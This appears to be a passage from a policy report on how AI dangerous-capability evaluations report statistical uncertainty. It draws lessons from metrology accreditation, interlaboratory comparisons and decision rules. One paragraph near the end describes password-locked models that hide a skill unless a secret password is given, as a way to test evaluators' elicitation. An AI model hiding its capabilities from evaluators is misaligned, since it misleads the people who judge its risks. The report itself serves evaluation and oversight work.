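The most specific official advice on statistics is voluntary. NIST AI 800-2, which the US standards agency published as a draft in January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and advises evaluators to quantify the uncertainty of their results. In February, NIST published separate guidance on the statistical models they could use. California's law gives such guidance a little indirect force by requiring developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, though they can choose which ones to adopt.

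In its July 2026 best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators for a power analysis, which means working out in advance how many tasks or attempts they need to detect a difference of a given size. This would let evaluators spot a test too small to support a rule-out before they run it.

The document does not cover how to interpret results, test agents, or run human uplift studies. These are large gaps for dangerous-capability evaluations, because every claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is an interpretation, and much of the evidence on hacking comes from agent tests. The network's separate advice on what evaluators should share includes uncertainty. An evaluator who follows both documents would plan a large enough question set and report the uncertainty in the results, but would get no official advice on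 whether those results show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### The case against fixed rules

A policy manager at the Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch called the EU's final Code overly prescriptive and said it would burden companies that signed it (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). That complaint was about the whole Code, but developers can make a reasonable case against fixed statistical rules.

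One argument against writing specific statistical methods into law is that the methods are immature. Even METR has had to correct an error in its published time horizons, and a law that named one formula could lock in a mistake. Requiring a minimum level of statistical power could be worse, because it might discourage small tests that are expensive but informative, such as 20 realistic hacking tasks or a trial in a real laboratory.

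These are good reasons not to put a formula in a law, but they do not justify omitting the uncertainty interval. A rule could let developers choose their method but require them to publish it, along with the interval and the number of tasks and attempts. It could also require them to report a test's statistical power without setting a minimum. Metrologists settled on a convention before statisticians agreed on the theory.

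Developers also work to tight schedules and may release a new model before finishing a large uplift study of the old one. But calculating an interval for a finished test adds almost no delay, and Samwald and colleagues already treat 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. If there is no time for a new trial, a developer can report the old trial's result with its interval and name the model the participants used.

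The worry about box-ticking is harder to answer, because medical journals had this problem with their checklists and intervals. AI developers could satisfy a rule with a narrow error bar that covers only how much the model's results vary between attempts. The rule would need to require developers to state what the interval covers, and someone would have to read those statements.

### From examples to requirements

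Small changes of wording could turn much of this advice into a duty.

| Text | What it has now | What could become a requirement | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, definition of internal validity | Sample size, significance and power as examples | Reporting sample size and power for every score behind a rule-out claim | The AI Office and the Code's drafters, with signatories' agreement |
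| EU Code, contents of the Model Report | Results and descriptions of the tests | Number of tasks and attempts, and a labeled interval | The same |
| EU Code, public summary | High-level descriptions | The interval and the threshold beside each published score | The same |
| California and New York laws | Summaries and developers' own frameworks | The same three items for each published score | State legislatures |
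| International network's best practices | Power analysis for a limited range of tests | Advice on agent tests, uplift studies and interpretation | Member governments, as guidance only |

The change to the Model Report is better than replacing "e.g." with "including" in the EU definition. The Code already lists what companies must describe about each test, so the drafters would only have to add one line. Replacing "e.g." would go too far, because it would make every item on the definition's list compulsory for every evaluation.

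European standards bodies offer a slower but stronger way to require uncertainty reporting. Under the AI Act, companies can rely on the Code until a harmonized European standard exists. A company that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A standard for dangerous-capability tests could require an uncertainty budget.

The AI Office can also act before the Code is revised. Samwald and colleagues specify that signatories should interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance, so the office could publish its view that a state-of-the-art evaluation includes an uncertainty interval. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories, meant to make companies apply the Code consistently, which could agree on a common table for reporting results.

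An information request would be even quicker. The AI Office could ask each developer for the number of tasks, number of attempts, threshold and upper bound behind every current rule-out claim. Companies that refused would risk a fine. But the AI Office would receive the answers in confidence, so outside researchers would still depend on what developers chose to include in their system cards.

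## How accreditation and laboratory comparisons check stated uncertainty

A regulator that asks developers for intervals still has to decide whether to trust them. An upper bound that leaves out half the sources of error looks just like a sound one on paper. Calibration laboratories are similarly tempted to understate their errors, because a smaller stated uncertainty attracts customers. Metrologists check stated uncertainty in two ways. Outside assessors inspect a laboratory's methods, and other laboratories measure the same object to see whether the stated uncertainty is realistic.

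### What accreditation requires

Accreditation is an outside body's formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to make particular measurements. The British Calibration Service, an early accreditation body, published guidance on uncertainty in electrical measurements in April 1977, 16 years before the GUM. Later editors aligned the guidance with the GUM and extended it to other measurements, such as mass and temperature. It is now *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023), published by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. The guide explains the international standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, without adding requirements.

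ISO/IEC 17025 treats evaluating uncertainty separately from reporting it. A calibration laboratory must evaluate the uncertainty of every calibration, including those of its own equipment. A testing laboratory must also evaluate uncertainty, and if the test method rules out a rigorous calculation, it must estimate the uncertainty from theory and practical experience, according to the clauses reproduced in *7.6 Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty*.

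An accredited laboratory must include the uncertainty in a test report when it matters to the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, or when it affects whether the result meets a limit. ILAC (2021), the international association of accreditation bodies, encourages laboratories to report it routinely so that they don't have to judge each case. Under these rules, a dangerous-capability score close to a threshold would need an uncertainty interval, because the uncertainty affects which side of the threshold the model is judged to be on.

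ILAC also suggests wording for what a laboratory could not evaluate, such as a statement that the uncertainty excludes error from sampling. A system card could similarly state that its uncertainty excludes error from weak elicitation.

Accreditation bodies reassess laboratories at regular intervals. A laboratory that fails a comparison normally has to find the cause and correct it. If it doesn't fix serious problems, the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its accreditation, or narrow the range of measurements the accreditation covers.

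Losing accreditation harms a laboratory because customers and regulators rely on it. ILAC's members accept results from each other's accredited laboratories, so a manufacturer can avoid repeating its tests in every country where it sells a product. Regulators use accredited results to check food, water and health services. Each accreditation body must also pass an evaluation by its peers before it joins ILAC's arrangement.

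### How a comparison works

Assessors can spot a missing line in an uncertainty budget, but they can't spot an error that nobody knows about. UKAS's *The Expression of Uncertainty in Testing* (2022) notes that comparisons between laboratories sometimes reveal such errors. A typical comparison has four steps:

1. The organizer sends the same item to each laboratory in turn. In a 2026 comparison run by INTA, Spain's aerospace research institute, the item is an electronic calibrator worth about €10,000.
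2. Each laboratory measures the item and reports a value with an expanded uncertainty, without seeing the other results.
3. The organizer sets a reference value, often from a laboratory with a much smaller uncertainty, and checks that the item has not changed on its travels.
4. The organizer divides each laboratory's difference from the reference value by the combined expanded uncertainty.

The result is the E_n score:

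E_n = (x − x_ref) / √(U² + U_ref²)

Here x and U are the laboratory's value and expanded uncertainty, and x_ref and U_ref are those of the reference. Eurachem, a network of analytical chemistry organizations, notes that the combined uncertainty corresponds to an interval of about 95%. A score between −1 and 1 is acceptable.

Suppose two laboratories measure the same metal weight and both find it 0.195 mg above its nominal mass. The reference value is 0.120 mg above nominal, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.030 mg. Laboratory A calculates its uncertainty from the full budget in the earlier weighing example, while Laboratory B counts only the scatter between its readings.

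| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the reference value | 0.075 mg | 0.075 mg |
| Stated expanded uncertainty | 0.079 mg | 0.060 mg |
| Combined expanded uncertainty | 0.085 mg | 0.067 mg |
| E_n score | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Outcome | Pass | Fail |

Laboratory B fails because it claimed too much precision, although its measurement was exactly as good as A's.

One comparison is a weak test, however. If the reference uncertainty is negligible and errors follow a normal distribution, a laboratory that states its uncertainty correctly fails about 5% of the time. A laboratory that states half its true uncertainty still passes 68% of the time. It would pass all of five independent comparisons only 15% of the time, so laboratories need to take part regularly.

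Understatement on that scale is realistic. The rate at which new measurements of physical constants have contradicted old ones suggests that the stated uncertainties were too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, if errors are normally distributed. Those figures come from published research, but accredited laboratories doing routine work may do better.

National metrology institutes have no higher laboratory to supply a reference value. In 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement under which the institutes compare their measurements directly. In these key comparisons, the participants usually calculate the reference value from their own results, often as a weighted average. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes each institute's difference from that value and the uncertainty of the difference. The institutes also review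 the uncertainties that others claim they can achieve. JCGM credits the GUM with supporting this mutual recognition.

### Deciding whether a result passes

A customer often wants to know whether a product meets a limit, and the answer can depend on how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires a decision rule for this, which the laboratory and customer normally agree on before the test.

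The simplest rule is to accept any measured value up to the limit. Under this rule, a product measured exactly at the limit has a 50% risk of being wrongly accepted, according to UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024). UKAS calls a decision that ignores uncertainty altogether "worthless", and a laboratory may use this rule only if it also caps the uncertainty. For example, it could pass a vehicle if the measured weight is less than 2,200 kg and the expanded uncertainty is no more than 100 kg.

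A stricter rule uses a guard band, a range just inside the limit where measured values do not pass. If the guard band is as wide as the 95% expanded uncertainty, the risk of wrongly accepting a value at the edge of the passing range is 2.5%.

Consider a developer whose danger threshold is a 50% success rate. Its model scores 42% on 60 independent tasks, so the standard error is 6.4 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is

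42 + 1.645 × 6.4 ≈ 52.5%

The same score passes or fails depending on the rule:

| Decision rule | Highest passing score on 60 tasks | Does 42% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Score must not exceed the threshold | 50% | Yes |
| Same, if the expanded uncertainty is at most 10 points | 18% | No, the uncertainty is 12.5 points |
| One-sided 95% upper bound must be below the threshold | 38% | No |
| Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval must be below the threshold | 37% | No |

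A model with a true success rate of 50% would score 42% or lower on this test about one time in eight, so the rule based only on the score is too weak when the danger is serious.

Guard bands also cause some models below the threshold to fail. Under the one-sided rule, a model with a true rate of 42%, which is below the threshold, would pass the 60-task test only a third of the time. With 200 tasks it would pass about three-quarters of the time, so the rule gives developers a reason to run larger tests.

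JCGM calls the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, and notes that the two sides often agree on how to balance them. In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the public bears most of the consumer's risk, but the developer chooses the acceptance rule. It would be better for a regulator or an outside standards body to choose it.

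UKAS also describes rules with a third outcome, such as "retest". A retest would suit the model that scored 42%, since the data do not show that it is above the threshold either. About 103 tasks would bring the upper bound down to 50% if the score stayed the same. The developer should fix the size of the second test in advance, because adding tasks until the model passes would raise the risk of a false rule-out.

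Comparisons and guard bands together discourage laboratories from overstating or understating their uncertainty. A laboratory could pass every comparison by claiming a very large uncertainty, but the guard band would then be so wide that almost nothing it tested could pass. If it claimed a tiny uncertainty to narrow the guard band, it would be more likely to fail the comparisons.

If the customer doesn't ask for a verdict, a laboratory can report just the value and its uncertainty and let the customer decide. AI evaluators could do the same and leave the decision to a regulator, which would also spare them from having to declare a client's model too dangerous.

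### Three institutes, one model

The closest thing to an interlaboratory comparison in AI took place in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. The results appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

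On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the institutes' first results differed by more than 5 points. They shared code and logs, and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers and how long they let the model reason. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways.

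The network did not say what the ± values on its scores represent. On GSM8K, they match one standard error for the test's 1,319 questions, so the last column of this table doubles them to give expanded uncertainties.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Size of E_n, UK against US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 1.02 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 9.4 |

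The SQuAD2.0 results miss the passing score by a wide margin, and even the corrected GSM8K results narrowly miss it. The institutes used the same questions, so luck in choosing them explains little of the gap between their results. The real disagreement is therefore probably worse than these scores indicate.

The American team spent extra time on its SQuAD2.0 prompts and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. If the institutes were trying to measure the model's best performance, the British error bar left out an elicitation error of at least 9 points. If each was measuring performance with its own prompt, they were measuring different quantities, so their results did not need to agree.

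The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, now advises evaluators to keep the scoring the same in every comparison, but allows different prompts when the aim is to get each model's best performance. That advice is sensible for comparing models. An organizer comparing evaluators would have to define the measured quantity more tightly, by specifying the token budget, the tools, and whether each team may write its own prompts.

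In a larger exercise on AI agents, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 40 hacking tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode, with ten attempts per task. They began with a common setup, and then each institute varied different settings, so the exercise was mainly a study of the settings rather than a check on whether three teams would get the same score.

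Seah and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model and reported 95% credible intervals. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, but raising the temperature lowered one AI model's success rate. That model is labelled Model E in the full report but Model F in UK AISI's web summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

If every institute used the same faulty test environment or grader, their scores could agree closely and all be wrong. In one part of the exercise, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. In a separate part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI graders disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time.

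In July 2026 AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026) labels the error bars as 95% confidence intervals and explains that Kimi K3's interval for overall hacking ability is wider than other models' because it is based on only 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its choice on any of them. If the tasks are independent, the upper bound on its success rate is 7%.

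This is good reporting by the standards of the field. But the two institutes published one joint result, so readers cannot tell whether the institutes would have reached the same answer separately. In the next joint test, each institute could run the same tasks alone and submit its score, with its full uncertainty, before seeing the other's.

### Keeping the test data secret

NIST began a different kind of program in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation. Organizations send in datasets that nobody else can see, so models can't have memorized the answers from published copies. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring. NIST (2026) promises that its public results will include "measures of uncertainty" but doesn't specify which ones.

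The program is at an early stage. It started with three tests and results from a single model, and will add very few tests in its first phase. The initial subjects are quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so it does not yet cover dangerous capabilities. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

NIST eventually wants the program to have hundreds of tests and enough security to hold sensitive but unclassified data. The program could then be suitable for some of the biology and hacking questions that developers now keep private. It would not check NIST's own errors, since a mistake in its grading software would affect every model. To find such mistakes, a second institute would need to run some of the hidden tests with its own software.

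### Who checks the evaluators

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form for reporting the context of an AI evaluation. Its six headings include who the evaluators are, what access and resources they had, and integrity, which covers how the company chose and paid them. They scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Three of the reports described the evaluators' background.

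These details affect how far readers can trust an interval. An evaluator with two days and a model that refuses questions can calculate the sampling error correctly and still miss most of what the model can do. But Staufer and colleagues scored only how much the reports disclosed. A report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying this. An audit card would therefore help an accreditation body but could not replace one.

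AVERI, a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, argues for independent audits of AI companies. It proposes a scale of assurance levels, with higher levels requiring deeper access and supporting more confidence in the findings. These audits could cover a developer's safety practices as well as its test results. To check a stated uncertainty interval, auditors would also need to repeat some of the measurements.

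Accreditation bodies could assess AI evaluators under an existing standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which applies to testing in general. NIST's accreditation program already uses it for laboratories that test cryptographic software. An AI evaluator could seek accreditation for one narrow test, such as running a fixed set of hacking tasks. The evaluator would gain little at present, because developers and governments accept dangerous-capability results from unaccredited evaluators.

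### What a real comparison would need

Comparisons are in one respect easier for AI evaluators than for metrologists, since every copy of an open model's weights is identical, while a metal weight can get scratched in transit. The organizer would still have to make sure every participant runs the model on the same software, because the 2024 pilot found that compressed versions and different hosting can change scores.

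The reference value is harder to set because nobody knows a model's true success rate under the best possible elicitation. An average of the participants' scores, as in a key comparison, would be too low if most of them elicited the model poorly. For capability tests, a better reference is probably the highest score that remains after checking for cheating and grading errors. In the SQuAD2.0 test, that would mean comparing the other institutes' scores with the American one.

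Researchers can also build a reference value into a model. They already train "password-locked" models, which perform badly on a task unless the prompt contains a secret password. The organizer of a comparison would measure the model's score with the password, then ask evaluators to recover the ability without it. Evaluators who reported an upper bound of 20% for a model that scored 60% when unlocked would have underestimated their elicitation error. A deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to uncover than one that ordinary prompting misses, so the exercise would test only part of an evaluator's competence.

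Limited access to models restricts what such comparisons can establish. Open models can be shared freely, but Kimi K3 performed well below the leading closed models in the joint test, and an evaluator who elicits a weaker model well may still fail with a stronger one. CAISI and AISI tested American closed models with system-level safeguards disabled, so evaluators without that access would not be measuring the same thing. To compare evaluators on a closed model, its developer would have to give several teams the same version. The EU Code requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, but it does not require those evaluators to run the same test.

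There are also few teams to compare. Three institutes ran the tests in the 2024 pilot and three ran the later hacking tests, so one bad result can distort the average. The network wants to support more outside evaluators, but acknowledges in its guidance that they will often be short of resources. An accreditation body would need assessors who understand both measurement and how to elicit a model's abilities, and would compete for them with AI companies and the evaluators themselves.
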